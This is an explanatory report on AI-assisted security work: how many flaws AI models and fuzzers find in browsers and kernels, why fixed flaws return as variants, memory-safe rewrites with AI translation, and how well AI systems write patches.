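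Mozilla rates a security bug as high if ordinary behaviour, such as opening a web page, could trigger it, and as moderate if the victim would also have to take unusual and complicated steps. A bug rated low may cause little more than a harmless crash. For memory errors, the engineers rely on the symptoms the sanitizer reports and assume that a determined attacker could exploit the flaw, generally without building an exploit to check. This saves time and reduces the risk of dismissing a dangerous flaw, but it also means that some of the 180 high-severity flaws may not be exploitable. Even if exploited, most would leave the attacker confined to the browser's sandbox, without control of the rest of the computer.

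### Fuzzilli and Big Sleep on V8

Google's comparison is cleaner because two of its tools search the same code at the same time. Groß compared them on V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, from April to September 2026. Fuzzilli is a fuzzer that generates JavaScript programs. Big Sleep is an AI agent that reviews each day's code changes and writes a test for any flaw it finds. Both tools focus on newly added code and report through the same system.

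The result depends heavily on what counts as a finding:

| What is counted | Fuzzilli | Big Sleep |
|---|---|---|
| All bug reports | 316 | 441 |
| Reports labelled as vulnerabilities | 178 | 95 |
| Vulnerabilities that led to a fix, excluding duplicates and intended behaviour | 37 | 45 |

Big Sleep has more total reports than Fuzzilli, partly because it initially found many faults in how V8 was configured, which were real but had little effect on security. Fuzzilli has more reports labelled as vulnerabilities, but many were duplicates. One flaw can crash a program in slightly different ways, and the reporting system sometimes treats each crash as a separate bug. When an engineer fixes the flaw, the other crashes can no longer be reproduced, and the system closes their reports without anyone reviewing them. After Groß removed such reports, Big Sleep had a small lead. He regards the two tools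 as roughly tied. He could not compare their cost per flaw because Google has not tuned either tool for it.

Groß measured the overlap between the tools in two ways. In the bug tracker, 25% of the vulnerabilities matched, but he notes that this method tends to underestimate overlap. One possible reason is that engineers fix a flaw one tool reports before the other tool gets to it. In experiments on vulnerabilities reported since 2023, he tested what each tool could have found and put the overlap at about 60%. By either measure, a large share of the flaws could be found by only one of the tools, so he recommends using both.

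### Estimating what both searchers missed

Overlap can also give an estimate of how many flaws neither searcher found. Biologists use the same method, known as capture-recapture, to count fish in a lake. They catch 100 fish, tag them and put them back. If they later catch 50 fish and 10 have tags, then about a fifth of the lake's fish are tagged, and the lake holds about 500. For two searches of a program:

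estimated total = first count × second count / number in common

The more two searchers' findings overlap, the larger the share of all the flaws they have probably found.

For V8, the two counts are 37 and 45, and their product is 1,665. The number of vulnerabilities that both tools found depends on whether the percentage is a share of all distinct vulnerabilities or of one tool's findings. The table shows both calculations, using Fuzzilli's 37 findings for the second. The rows that apply the 60% figure to these counts are only illustrative, because that figure comes from a different set of vulnerabilities.

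| Assumed overlap | In common | Distinct flaws found | Estimated total | Found by neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% of all distinct flaws | 16 | 66 | 104 | 38 |
| 25% of Fuzzilli's flaws | 9 | 73 | 185 | 112 |
| 60% of all distinct flaws | 31 | 51 | 54 | 3 |
| 60% of Fuzzilli's flaws | 22 | 60 | 76 | 16 |

Depending on the assumptions, the two tools together either found nearly all the flaws or missed more than they found. The estimates cover only the kind of code both tools monitored, which was mostly new, so they don't measure how many old flaws remain in V8.

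The formula also assumes that the second searcher is equally likely to find a flaw whether or not the first found it, which is rarely true. Suppose a program has 200 flaws, of which 100 are easy and 100 are beyond both searchers. If each searcher independently finds 50 of the easy flaws, about 25 will be the same, and the formula gives 50 × 50 / 25 = 100, half the true total. Shared blind spots make the estimate too low because the formula leaves out flaws that neither searcher can find.

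Fuzzilli and Big Sleep work so differently that they may share fewer blind spots than two language models would. If each is good at finding what the other misses, their findings could overlap little even when few flaws are left, and an estimate based on that overlap would be too high. Two models trained on similar data are more worrying. They could find almost the same set of flaws, which would make a program look nearly clean until a model with different strengths searched it.

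### Chrome, Linux and Zhipu's findings

Chrome as a whole had an even larger burst of security fixes than Firefox. Google fixed 1,072 security bugs in the two versions of Chrome released in June 2026, compared with 1,036 in the previous 23 versions combined, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Google* (2026). The average rose from 45 per version to 536.

These flaws were in code that AI systems had already searched. Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026) traces the company's use of language models on Chrome back to 2023, when they helped fuzzers reach more of the code. By 2025, Big Sleep was finding flaws in V8 and in Chrome's graphics code. Early in 2026, Google built a new harness that used its Gemini model to search the wider browser, and one of the flaws it found had been in the code for more than 13 years. Google then added a knowledge base of Chrome's past vulnerabilities and code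 history, as well as support for several models. As with Firefox, the harness and the models improved at the same time, so the June figures can't show how much each contributed.

Chrome's counts seem to have fallen since June. *Chrome and Firefox Updates Patch Dozens of Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) describes updates to the two browsers at the start of September. The next pair of updates in this record came four weeks later and fixed more than 100 flaws between them, according to *Chrome, Firefox Updates Patch Over 100 Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026). If 76 of those were in Firefox, Chrome's share could have been as low as a few dozen, far fewer than in either June version. But Google also updates Chrome between major versions, and a small update fixes fewer flaws. Public counts may also leave out flaws that a browser maker found itself, since some makers don't request CVEs for those.

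Reports on the Linux kernel give large totals but no comparable counts from successive models. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Cyber Model Found Ways to Attack Nearly 1,000 Linux Flaws* (2026) quotes an Axios report that OpenAI's system identified 1,724 flaws, whereas Bot Mutiny writes that GPT-6 Cyber reproduced them. Reproducing a flaw that someone else has found reveals nothing about how many undiscovered ones remain. Fadilpašić reports that a third were already under public discussion, so at most about 1,150 could have been new, and kernel developers may have known privately about some of those. OpenAI had also been searching the kernel with earlier models, and its *Daybreak* (2026) mentioned in June that critical vulnerabilities had been found and patched there. Without comparable counts from those earlier searches, the November total can't show whether the yield rose or fell.

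Zhipu's total of 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 projects is also hard to attribute to one model. SC Media credits GLM-5.3, but Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* attributes more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of them critical or high in severity, to the company's GLM models in general. GLM-5.2 or other earlier models may therefore have found some of them. The projects average about nine flaws each and include the Linux kernel and widely used VMware and Apache software.

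Separate counts for GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 on the same projects would be especially useful. The two share a base model, so the difference would show how much GLM-5.3 gained from further training on cyber tasks in controlled environments. The combined total still shows that a company with open-weight models can produce thousands of findings, including some in a kernel that American models, fuzzers and people had already searched.

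### Are yields falling anywhere?

Firefox and Chrome are the only programs here whose counts show any sign of falling. Both counts were highest between April and June and lower in September. Fixing hundreds of flaws in a few months probably left fewer to find, and in May Mozilla was pleased with its progress but acknowledged that flaws remained. However, the September figures come from different kinds of release, and Firefox's count rose again in October when OpenAI's findings arrived. Most likely, each method is running out of easy flaws to find in these two browsers, while a better model or harness still finds more.

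Mozilla says that replacing the model in its harness is trivial, so it could compare Opus 4.6, Mythos Preview and a current model by running each on today's Firefox with the same budget. If Mythos Preview found very little and the current model found a great deal, the remaining flaws would mostly be ones that require a better model. Engineers could also work out when each flaw entered the code, as Ozment and Schechter did for OpenBSD, and count the old flaws separately from the new.

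Flaws in old code can eventually run out, but developers keep introducing new ones. Fuzzilli and Big Sleep found between 51 and 73 distinct vulnerabilities in V8 in six months, or about 8 to 12 a month, while searching mainly newly added code. Even if later models find nothing more in the old code, a browser team will have to keep fixing flaws at about the rate its developers introduce them.

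## Why fixed flaws return as variants

Some of the flaws that a new model finds in an already searched program are variants of earlier flaws rather than separate mistakes. For example, Mythos Preview found a certificate flaw still open after wolfSSL had released a repair for it. If variants make up a large share of what new models find, more thorough repairs would noticeably reduce the number of reports.

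### Three ways a flaw comes back

The clinic's website illustrates all three causes. Suppose its developers learn that any patient can open another patient's test results, and they add the missing permission check to the results page. They forget to add it to the download version, so patients can still get each other's results that way. The programmer who wrote the results page may also have made the same mistake on the prescriptions page. Or someone may redesign the site three years later and remove the check because it looks unnecessary, which brings back the original flaw.

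Attackers have exploited flaws with each of these causes. *A Year in Review of 0-days Exploited In-The-Wild in 2020* (Maddie Stone, 2021) describes four similar flaws in Internet Explorer that one group exploited between 2018 and early 2020. Microsoft's patch for the flaw discovered in September 2019 didn't stop the original demonstration from working, so Microsoft released another patch in November. By January 2020 the group was exploiting another variant. The group saved work by using the same exploit method all four times.

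Companies that use the same code can share its flaws. Apple and Microsoft each took over the same Adobe font code more than 20 years ago and have maintained separate versions since. A researcher reported a flaw in Microsoft's version in November 2014, and in 2020 attackers exploited a very similar one in Apple's. Stone doubts that anyone would have expected Apple to pick up the earlier fix, since neither company's code was the official source for the other's.

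Later changes to the code can also undo a thorough repair. Stone (2022) traced a flaw in WebKit, the engine inside Apple's Safari browser, that developers had fixed in 2013. They had closed every route to it, including ones the original report did not mention, and had added a test. In 2016, two large clean-ups of the code removed the protection. The second changed 95 files, and Stone thinks no reviewer could have understood the security effects of every change. The flaw stayed in the code for five years, until Apple fixed it again in January 2022 because attackers were using it.

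### How often attackers use variants

Stone worked at Project Zero, whose yearly reviews of zero-days used in real attacks included counts of variants. The team calls a patch complete if it is both correct, meaning it leaves no way to exploit the vulnerability, and comprehensive, meaning it applies the fix everywhere the code needs it. The table combines Stone's 2020 review, a mid-year count by Stone (2022) and Google's *The Ups and Downs of 0-days* (2023).

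| Period | Zero-days detected in attacks | Variants of earlier flaws | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 24 | 6 | 25% |
| 1 January to 15 June 2022 | 18 | at least 9 | at least 50% |
| All of 2022 | 41 | 17 | 41% |

Attackers had already used the earlier flaw in eight of the 17 cases from 2022, so the software's makers had clear warning that the code was a target. Google lists only two of the 17 as fixes that a later change undid, which suggests that incomplete repairs and repeated mistakes are more common causes.

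Stone (2022) judged only two of the 58 zero-days in *A Year in Review of 0-days Used In-the-Wild in 2021* to be novel. The other 56 resembled publicly known flaws, but that does not mean each was a variant of a particular flaw. The main findings do not give an overall share of variants.

The higher share in 2022 doesn't prove that repairs got worse. Google says defenders may have become better at recognising variants or at detecting attacks that use them, attackers may have used more variants, or fixes may have become less comprehensive. It thinks the cause is probably a combination of these. With so few cases, chance could also explain much of the difference between 25% and 41%.

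Stone estimated that more comprehensive patches and regression tests, which check that an old flaw has not returned, could have prevented at least half of the zero-days detected in early 2022. The share of attacks prevented might have been smaller, because attackers take the path of least resistance (Beer, 2022), and a group that can't use a variant may look for another flaw or steal a password. But the group would have to do more work, and Project Zero aimed to force attackers to start again each time.

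The 2022 count of variants appears to be the latest. *A review of zero-day in-the-wild exploits in 2023* (Stone and Sadowski, 2024) reports 97 zero-days for that year but not how many were variants. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) reports 90 for 2025, also without a variant count. No published trend therefore shows whether repairs have become more complete since 2022.

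### SharePoint and React

Two cases from 2025 show how much trouble an incomplete fix can cause. SharePoint is Microsoft's software for storing and sharing an organisation's documents, and many customers run it on their own servers. In May, a participant in a hacking competition demonstrated a critical flaw in SharePoint, and Microsoft released a patch in July. A Microsoft spokesperson confirmed that the patch did not work (Pearson, 2025, *Microsoft knew of SharePoint security flaw but failed to effectively patch it*).

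On 19 July Microsoft announced that attackers were breaking into SharePoint servers. Microsoft acknowledged in *Customer guidance for SharePoint vulnerability CVE-2025-53770* (2025) that the July update had only "partially addressed" the vulnerabilities. The attackers targeted around 100 organisations over one weekend, according to Claims Journal's *Microsoft Knew of SharePoint Security Flaw But Failed to Effectively Patch It* (2025), and Microsoft blamed three groups based in China. Microsoft then released more comprehensive updates, so customers who had promptly installed the July update had to update again.

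It is hard to say how many of these break-ins a complete patch would have prevented. The security company Check Point saw the first attempts on 7 July, before any patch was available, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft pins on-prem SharePoint attacks on Chinese threat actors*. heise online's *Gaps in Microsoft SharePoint* reports that the attacks of 17 July used the original flaws, not the variants that got around the patch, so some victims may not have installed the July update. Still, Cybersecurity Dive reports that the attacks appear to have escalated because the patches were incomplete.

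Defenders did better in the React case. React is a popular open-source library for building websites, and its Server Components run part of a site on the server. In early December 2025, React's developers released an emergency fix for React2Shell, a flaw with the maximum severity score of 10.0 that let attackers run their own code on the server. The Hacker News (2025) reports that attackers exploited it.

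Within about a week, outside researchers trying to get around the fix found two more vulnerabilities in the same component. One let an attacker make a server hang, and the other could expose a site's source code. React (2025) announced them on 11 December and told everyone who had installed the emergency fix to update again. The first repair for the hanging problem was incomplete, and the remaining flaw received its own CVE entry.

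Story and Markbåge (2025), who work on the website framework Next.js, write that the original patch for React2Shell remained fully effective and that neither new flaw let an attacker run code. In Project Zero's terms, the patch was correct, but the code around it contained other flaws that nobody had looked for closely enough. The React team considers such follow-up discoveries normal after a critical vulnerability, according to Security Boulevard's *React Fixes Two New RSC Flaws as Security Teams Deal with React2Shell* (2025).

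### What a published fix reveals

A search of a large program normally begins with little idea of where a flaw might be. A published fix shows which part of the program had a flaw, what the programmer got wrong and what the maintainers did about it. The search can then narrow to whether the fix blocks every route to the flaw and whether the same mistake occurs elsewhere. Defenders and attackers can both start this narrower search as soon as the fix is public.

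In its 2022 review, Google reports that researchers and attackers were increasingly finding the same vulnerabilities, and suggests that this is partly because published research gives many readers similar ideas. *ZDI Threat Hunting 2024* (Girnus, 2025) reports that a Zero Day Initiative team, which studies attacks to protect customers, found additional variants of the zero-days it saw attackers use in 2024.

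AI models are well suited to searching for variants of a known flaw, and Google's Big Sleep began with this task. In 2024 its developers thought it suited the models of the time better than searching without a starting point. They gave the agent recent changes to SQLite, and it found an exploitable memory error, which the maintainers fixed before release. Big Sleep's daily reviews of new V8 code in 2026 no longer require a known flaw as a starting point.

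Anthropic reported a similar result in February 2026, this time in old code. Claude Opus 4.6 found a flaw in Ghostscript, a widely used program for processing PDF and PostScript files. The developers had earlier added a missing safety check in one place, and the model found another place where the same check was missing. Anyone who read the earlier fix could have looked for other such places, but few people have time to do this for every fix in a program's history, while a model can work through thousands.

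Attackers can use models in the same way. *Google Finds AI Tool Turning Security Patches Into Exploits* (Laurente-Ticong, 2026) describes a tool that Google discovered in November. In InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026), the developer Anil Madhavapeddy argues that AI agents need only public clues. A fix that leaves a variant open may therefore be more dangerous in 2026 than it was in 2020, when finding the variant took a skilled person's time.

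### How many AI findings are variants?

Nobody appears to have published what share of AI-found vulnerabilities are variants of fixed ones. Google has studied AI-found flaws as a group, and *AI Is Changing the Pace and Profile of Vulnerability Discovery* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that they are more likely than others to let an attacker run code remotely. But a flaw's severity does not indicate whether it is a variant of an earlier one.

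Project Zero's percentages can't be used to estimate how many of the 81 vulnerabilities that GPT-6 Cyber found in Firefox are variants. They describe flaws that attackers chose to use and that somebody detected. Attackers favour variants because they take little effort, while a defender's model may search files where nobody has ever fixed anything. If the percentages did apply, about 20 of the 81 would be variants at the 2020 rate and about 34 at the 2022 rate.

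The way people run a search also affects the share of variants among the flaws it finds. Google's harness for Chrome includes a knowledge base of past vulnerabilities, which probably steers the model towards variants. A high share of variants from that harness could reflect its instructions more than the quality of Chrome's repairs.

To measure the share properly, reviewers would need to record a few facts about each AI finding:

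- the earlier fixed flaw it is related to, if there is one
- whether the cause was an incomplete fix, a repeated mistake or a later change that undid the fix
- when the flaw entered the code, and when the earlier fix was released
- whether the model had seen the earlier fix or had received instructions to look for variants

For comparison, they would also need the same facts about flaws that people and fuzzers found in the same program. Two reviewers should classify each flaw separately, because the boundary between related and unrelated flaws is unclear. Stone concedes, for example, that someone could reasonably dispute whether one of the earlier Chrome flaws in the 2020 list was related closely enough.

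A random sample of 300 of the thousands of vulnerabilities that Anthropic has disclosed in open-source projects would be enough to estimate the share of variants to within about six percentage points, if the projects' records were good enough to trace each flaw's history. Mozilla could do the same for the vulnerabilities that three models found in Firefox. If many of the later findings were variants of flaws that Mozilla had fixed after the earlier searches, the rise and fall in the counts would partly reflect how well it fixed them, not only how many separate mistakes the browser contained.

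### Checking a fix before release

Maintainers can prevent many variants with work that Stone recommends doing before a fix goes out:

1. Find the root cause, which the one input in a report may not reveal.
2. Search for siblings. Developers look for the same pattern elsewhere in the code and examine the faulty component more closely. They can also ask why their fuzzers missed the flaw, then adjust them.
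3. Test the fix against the root cause. Stone encourages software makers to show the planned fix to whoever reported the flaw, since that person already knows the code and may see a way around it.
4. Add regression tests and run them on every later version.

The Safari flaw shows why a regression test may not be enough. Developers had added one in 2013, but it tested a different route to the flaw than the one the 2016 changes reopened. Other protections added in 2013 also stopped the test from triggering the flaw. Each route needs its own test, but a design that rules out the mistake, such as using a memory-safe language, is safer still.

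A second repair can also go wrong. In February 2020 Google's Sergei Glazunov noticed that a fix for a Chrome flaw from the previous November had left a route to the flaw open. Chrome's developers responded with a more cautious patch, which introduced another vulnerability. *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D* found that AI-written fixes, too, often closed only some of the routes to a flaw.

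This checking takes time, and Project Zero acknowledges that protecting users quickly can conflict with fixing a flaw comprehensively. The right balance depends on who already knows about the flaw. If a researcher has reported it privately and there are no signs of attacks, taking a few extra days to look for siblings adds little risk for users, and the maintainers can release all the fixes together. If they publish one fix first, they point attackers to any siblings that remain.

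When attackers are already using the flaw, as with SharePoint, every day of delay leaves more customers exposed. Releasing a partial fix immediately is then often better, provided the maintainers keep searching for variants, tell users that another update may follow and have people available to write it. A large company can usually assign a second team to that search, but a volunteer with fifty other AI reports waiting may have to choose between checking the last fix and starting the next.

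## Removing whole classes of flaw

Maintainers have fewer variants to look for if programmers can't make the original mistake again. Gaynor's database function stopped programmers from introducing SQL injection flaws in one old program. Developers can prevent other classes of flaw with a safer language, checks by the compiler or processor, isolation, better interfaces or formal proof, but each method still allows some classes.

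### What each method covers

A memory-safe language prevents memory errors, such as the overflow an overlong message can cause. Rust, one such language, tracks how much space a program has reserved and stops the program before it writes past the end of that space. The Rust compiler, which turns source code into a working program, also rejects code that might use memory after freeing it.

In *Solving the memory safety problem, once and for all* (2026), Dan Wallach of DARPA, the American military's research agency, considers what rewriting all C and C++ code in safe Rust would do. It would eliminate buffer overflows, use of freed memory and type confusion (treating one kind of data as another). Integer overflows and some other errors would be less of a problem, but attacks that exploit the processor's timing, such as Spectre, would remain. A Rust program that stops safely can also cause trouble,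 as when an unhandled missing value led to an outage at Cloudflare in November 2025.

Rust programmers can mark code "unsafe" to bypass some of the language's checks, which they need to do to control hardware and work with C. Vander Stoep (2025) reports in *Rust in Android* that about 4% of Android's Rust code is unsafe. Google found a buffer overflow in this unsafe code shortly before release. Android's memory allocator, which gives programs the memory they request, had put forbidden zones around large blocks, so the overflow would have caused a crash without giving an attacker control.

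Processors can make similar checks. With memory tagging, the processor labels each block of memory and each pointer to it, and halts the program if the labels don't match. Apple includes this in the iPhone 17 and M5 Macs. Tagging protects old C code without a rewrite, but it works only on new hardware and only against memory errors. Compilers can also add checks that make exploits harder to build. Okhravi, Ogden and colleagues (2026) write in *TRACTOR Benchmark for Evaluating C to Rust Translators* that decades of such defences have helped but haven't eliminated the underlying classes of flaw.

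Isolation, such as a browser's sandbox, works against flaws of any class, but it only limits the damage and leaves the flaw in place.

A well-designed interface can remove classes of flaw unrelated to memory. In cross-site scripting, for example, a website inserts one visitor's text into a page in a way that makes other visitors' browsers run it as code. Gaynor points out that the web framework Django automatically converts such text into a harmless form, and that React keeps text separate from the page's code. This works when the dangerous step is easy to recognise and developers can block every other way of doing it.

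A formal proof shows mathematically that a program meets a written specification. It can rule out any class of flaw, but only if the specification forbids it. If the clinic's specification said only that visitors must log in, a proof could show that the website met it despite the missing permission check. Murphy and Stone think formal verification may suit some well-equipped companies, but not the many organisations that depend on old software.

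### Android's record

Google began moving new Android code to memory-safe languages around 2019. The shares below come from Google (2024) and Vander Stoep, and the 2019 count comes from The Hacker News (2025). Google projected the 2024 count from the 27 memory errors recorded by September.

| Year | Memory errors as a share of Android vulnerabilities | Number of memory errors |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 76% | 223 |
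| 2024 | 24% | about 36 |
| 2025 | under 20% | not given |

The number of memory errors fell along with their share, so the share didn't fall only because other flaws became more common. If the shares and counts describe the same set of flaws, Android's total number of flaws fell from about 293 to 150, while flaws of other kinds rose from about 70 to 114. According to Google, memory errors are more likely than other flaws to be severe and to attract attackers, so the risk probably fell by more than the total did. Google was also making its older C and C++ code safer in the same years, so the new languages don't account for all of the improvement.

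Vander Stoep reports that Android has about 5 million lines of Rust, in which Google had found one potential memory vulnerability, the overflow it caught before release. That is 0.2 per million lines, compared with about 1,000 per million in Android's C and C++ code. The Rust code is newer, so people have had less time to find its flaws. But even if they eventually found 50, the density would be 10 per million lines, a hundredth of the figure for C and C++.

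### Why changing only new code helps

Most of Android's code was still in unsafe languages in 2024. Google explains the fall in memory errors by the fact that vulnerabilities are concentrated in new and recently changed code. People find and fix flaws over time, so fewer remain in older code. If a flaw lasts L years on average, the share of flaws still present after t years is:

share remaining = e^(−t/L)

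If flaws last 2.5 years on average, as Google assumed in its simulation, five-year-old code has about 13.5% (e⁻²) of its original flaws, so its flaw density is 7.4 times lower than that of new code. A 2022 study of open-source software found longer lifetimes, which would make the density 3.4 times lower.

A hypothetical team writes C code that adds 400 memory errors a year, which last 2.5 years on average. The total settles at 400 × 2.5 = 1,000, when the team is fixing errors as fast as it adds them. The table shows what happens if the team then writes half or all of its new code in Rust, assuming that the Rust code adds no memory errors and nobody rewrites the old code.

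| Years after the change | All new code in C | Half in Rust | All in Rust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 835 | 670 |
| 2 | 1,000 | 725 | 449 |
| 5 | 1,000 | 568 | 135 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 509 | 18 |

After five years, the team that writes only Rust has to fix about 54 memory errors a year instead of 400. That leaves more time to fix other flaws.

This arithmetic may underestimate how many flaws remain in old code. Researchers can measure a flaw's lifetime only after someone finds it, so the averages leave out flaws that nobody had found yet. AI models have since found some, including the one that had been in Firefox for 20 years. When a new model finds many such flaws, old code looks worse than the curve predicts, although fixing them reduces the number that remain.

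### Translating old code with AI

Rewriting old code in a language such as Rust would remove its memory errors without anyone having to find them first. The usual objection is cost. Wallach, who manages DARPA's TRACTOR programme, cites an industry estimate of $1 trillion to rewrite a billion lines, or $1,000 a line. The programme's goal, according to DARPA's *TRACTOR*, is to translate C automatically into Rust as good as a skilled Rust programmer would write. Six teams began work in June 2025.

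Older translators follow fixed rules. Galois' *CRISP & CLEAR* explains that they produce long, unsafe Rust code, which gives little of the protection people want from the language. Language models can write safer and more natural Rust, but they make mistakes.

MIT Lincoln Laboratory tests the teams' translators by running the C and Rust versions on the same inputs and comparing the results. Okhravi and colleagues stress that passing these tests doesn't prove the two programs equivalent. The laboratory also counts the unsafe operations in each translation, but the count needs interpretation. For example, one team produced a safe function along with an unsafe wrapper that performed the whole computation and never called the safe function.

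*IDEAS for TRACTOR* (Arvinte and Cornelius, 2026), from a team at Intel, describes a tool that has a language model translate a program piece by piece and rejects unsafe code. The team tried it on 80 test projects of 150 to 3,000 lines. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, 73 translations passed all their tests, or 75 when the tool used test results during translation. With GPT-5.4, 63 passed, or 70 when the tool used test results. Some projects had only one test, so a pass can be very weak evidence that a translation is correct.

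The team also translated about 112,000 lines of code built around libgit2, a library for the version-control system Git, this time without tests. The Rust code compiled and contained no unsafe sections, but one command crashed immediately. The model had compared the memory addresses of two items instead of their contents, and elsewhere it had left file functions as empty placeholders. A developer with an AI assistant spent 8 hours and about $6.50 on repairs. The benchmark script then ran without crashing, and the command that had crashed gave exactly the right output on the repository the team tested.

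The translation cost about 55 cents for each of 4,600 pieces, which comes to roughly $2,500, or just over 2 cents a line. That is far less than $1,000 a line, but it doesn't include the cost of showing that the rest of the program works. Wallach thinks evidence that the new program is equivalent to the old one is harder to produce than the translation itself, especially since old programs often lack good tests.

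Companies have had their best results where good tests already existed. Anthropic reports that its staff used Claude to move Bun, a toolkit for running JavaScript, from Zig to Rust in less than two weeks. Zig is not memory-safe, and The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* reports that memory bugs had occurred continually. The new version passed Bun's entire test suite, which contains a million checks according to Willison (2026). Even so, 19 things that had worked before turned out to be broken after the merge, and the developers fixed them. *Ladybird adopts Rust, with help from AI* (Willison, 2026) recounts that the Ladybird browser's developer likewise started with parts that had extensive tests.

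Google used AI to help rewrite giflib, a C library for reading GIF images, in Rust. It checked the result with differential fuzzing, which runs both versions on the same generated inputs and compares their outputs. According to InfoQ's *Google Rewrites Critical C Dependencies to Rust Using AI and Differential Fuzzing* (2026), the Rust version was as fast as the original, but the translation still needed human oversight.

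AI can also write missing tests. Intel's team asked Mythos Preview to write tests for 68 small C libraries. The tests exercised 88% of the branches on average, at a median cost of $4.20 per library. Translations guided by these tests did as well as those guided by experts' tests, but no project was longer than 3,500 lines.

Developers don't have to translate everything. Wallach would start with parsers, the code that reads files and messages from outside, because attackers can reach them easily and they account for a large share of vulnerabilities. Chrome's developers have already replaced its parsers for PNG images, JSON data and web fonts with Rust versions. Some old code will have to stay as it is. Arvinte and Cornelius point out that firmware that controls hardware directly can't be entirely safe Rust, and some devices may not support Rust at all. They recommend memory tagging as extra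 protection in these cases.

### New errors from translation

*Re-Testing LLM-Based C-to-Rust Translations Against Their Original C* (Hassnain, 2026) is the most thorough check of AI systems that translate C to Rust. It surveyed 34 systems, retested the 11 that had released runnable code in both languages, and found errors in the translations from all 11. Of the 160 defects it found, 93 caused wrong outputs or crashes on ordinary inputs. For example, one translation of a standard tool for showing the end of a file returned the last three lines when the user requested the last three bytes.

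The translators' own checks had accepted 86 defective translations. For 81 of those, the check had never compared the original program and its translation on an input that revealed the defect. One system, VERT, used a model checker, which checks whether two programs agree on every input within set limits. It approved 21 defective translations because a set-up error kept it from reaching the comparison. One of these returned 9 for an input of 3, when it should have returned 15.

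The true number of defects is probably higher. When Hassnain planted errors in the translations, the tests caught between 20% and 91% of them, depending on the system. But the systems are research tools, and some used much older models, so their error rates may not apply to a company's translation in late 2026. Most of the defects also aren't obviously vulnerabilities, since an attacker may gain nothing from a tool that prints the wrong lines.

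Some changes that look harmless could still affect security. One translated library for reading tables of data could no longer tell an empty field from a field containing empty quotation marks. If another program used that difference to decide who gets access, the translation would have created a vulnerability without any memory error.

### Flaws that safe languages leave

A perfect translation also preserves mistakes in the program's logic. If someone translated the clinic's website exactly, patients could still read each other's results. wolfSSL could have omitted its certificate check in Rust just as easily as in C. Gaynor replies that better tools and interfaces can make nearly every kind of flaw less likely to recur, even if they can't rule it out. Even with a single permission check for the whole clinic website, someone would have to write the right rule.

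Ubuntu, a version of Linux, has replaced many of its basic commands with Rust versions. Botmonster Tech's *Big Rust rewrites of 2026* (2026) counts 44 security advisories for the new tools, none of them for memory errors. Rust had therefore prevented the class of flaw it was meant to prevent, but the tools still needed fixes for other kinds.

No published count seems to show whether the flaws AI models find are shifting towards these remaining classes. Google's finding that AI-found flaws more often allow remote code execution describes their effect, not their cause. Such a count would also depend on how people set up searches, since sanitizers can confirm memory errors but not missing permission checks. A rise in logic flaws might therefore mean that programs contain fewer memory errors, or only that harnesses have become better at confirming other flaws.

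### Flaws in code that AI writes

AI also adds flaws by writing new code. In April 2026 Schneier wrote that programs made on demand by AI were "generally filled with vulnerabilities". He blamed both the models and users who don't understand security. This is his expert opinion rather than a measurement, and he expected models to improve. He also noted that attackers usually can't inspect a program made for one person or company, though many such programs will stay in use for a long time.

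Hassnain measured results for translation, where the new code can be checked against the original program. A developer who asks for a new program often has nothing to check it against. ISRG recommends using language models to review all new code for vulnerabilities, and expects stricter languages such as Rust to lead to more correct code on the first attempt.

The effect on defenders depends on both the amount and the quality of the code AI adds. Suppose the C team in the earlier example uses AI to write twice as much code, with the same density of flaws. The team adds 800 memory errors a year, and the total settles at 2,000 instead of 1,000. If AI searches also halve the average life of a flaw, the total stays at 1,000, but the team has to fix 800 flaws a year instead of 400.

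## How well AI writes security fixes

AI increases the number of flaws developers have to fix, but it can also write some of the fixes. Automated repair tools that predate language models did poorly. According to research cited in *Evaluating LLMs for One-Shot Patching of Real and Artificial Vulnerabilities* (2025), they produced a testable patch for about 20% of real vulnerabilities. Only about 44% of those patches fixed the flaw without breaking something else, so the tools repaired about 9% of the vulnerabilities.

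### How automated repair works

Repair systems that use language models mostly follow the same steps:

1. Reproduce the flaw. The system runs an input that triggers it and records what happens.
2. Locate the cause. A sanitizer's report shows where the program stopped, but the programmer's mistake may be somewhere else.
3. Propose a change to the code.
4. Run tests. The system rebuilds the program, tries the original input again and runs the project's existing tests. If anything fails, it goes back to an earlier step with the new information.
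5. Review the patch. A person, or sometimes a second model, judges whether it removes the cause and leaves the program working as intended.

A patch is plausible if it passes the automatic tests, and correct if it also deserves to pass the review. Suppose a program reserves space for a 100-character message, and a bug report shows that a 150-character message crashes it. A patch that rejects only messages of exactly 150 characters is plausible, because it stops the reported crash, but not correct, because a 151-character message still crashes the program.

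### DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

The largest test of such systems so far was the AI Cyber Challenge, which DARPA ran from 2023 to 2025. Seven of 42 teams reached the final in August 2025. Each finalist's system worked for about 143 hours without human help on tasks built from real open-source programs, according to *SoK: DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026). Each team could spend up to $85,000 on cloud computing and $50,000 on language models.

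The organisers planted 63 flaws, 40 in C code and 23 in Java. They wrote most of the flaws by hand, inspired by past vulnerabilities, so that models could not recall the answers from training. A patch earned up to six points, and an input that triggered a flaw earned up to two. A team that got half of its submissions on a task wrong lost only 6% of its points for that task.

DARPA first announced that the finalists had found 77% of the planted flaws and patched 61%, figures that still appear in DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*. Those percentages assumed 70 planted flaws. An editor's note on DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) corrects the number to 63, which raises both percentages:

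| Result | Number | Share of 70, as first announced | Share of 63, as corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws found | 54 | 77% | 86% |
| Planted flaws patched | 43 | 61% | 68% |

These totals combine the results of all seven finalists, so a flaw counts as patched if any one system patched it. Individual systems differed greatly. Team Atlanta, the winner, earned 171 points for patches, while Trail of Bits, second overall, earned 101 and Lacrosse, last, earned 5. Some of the difference came from reliability rather than skill at writing patches, since several systems stopped working partway through the final.

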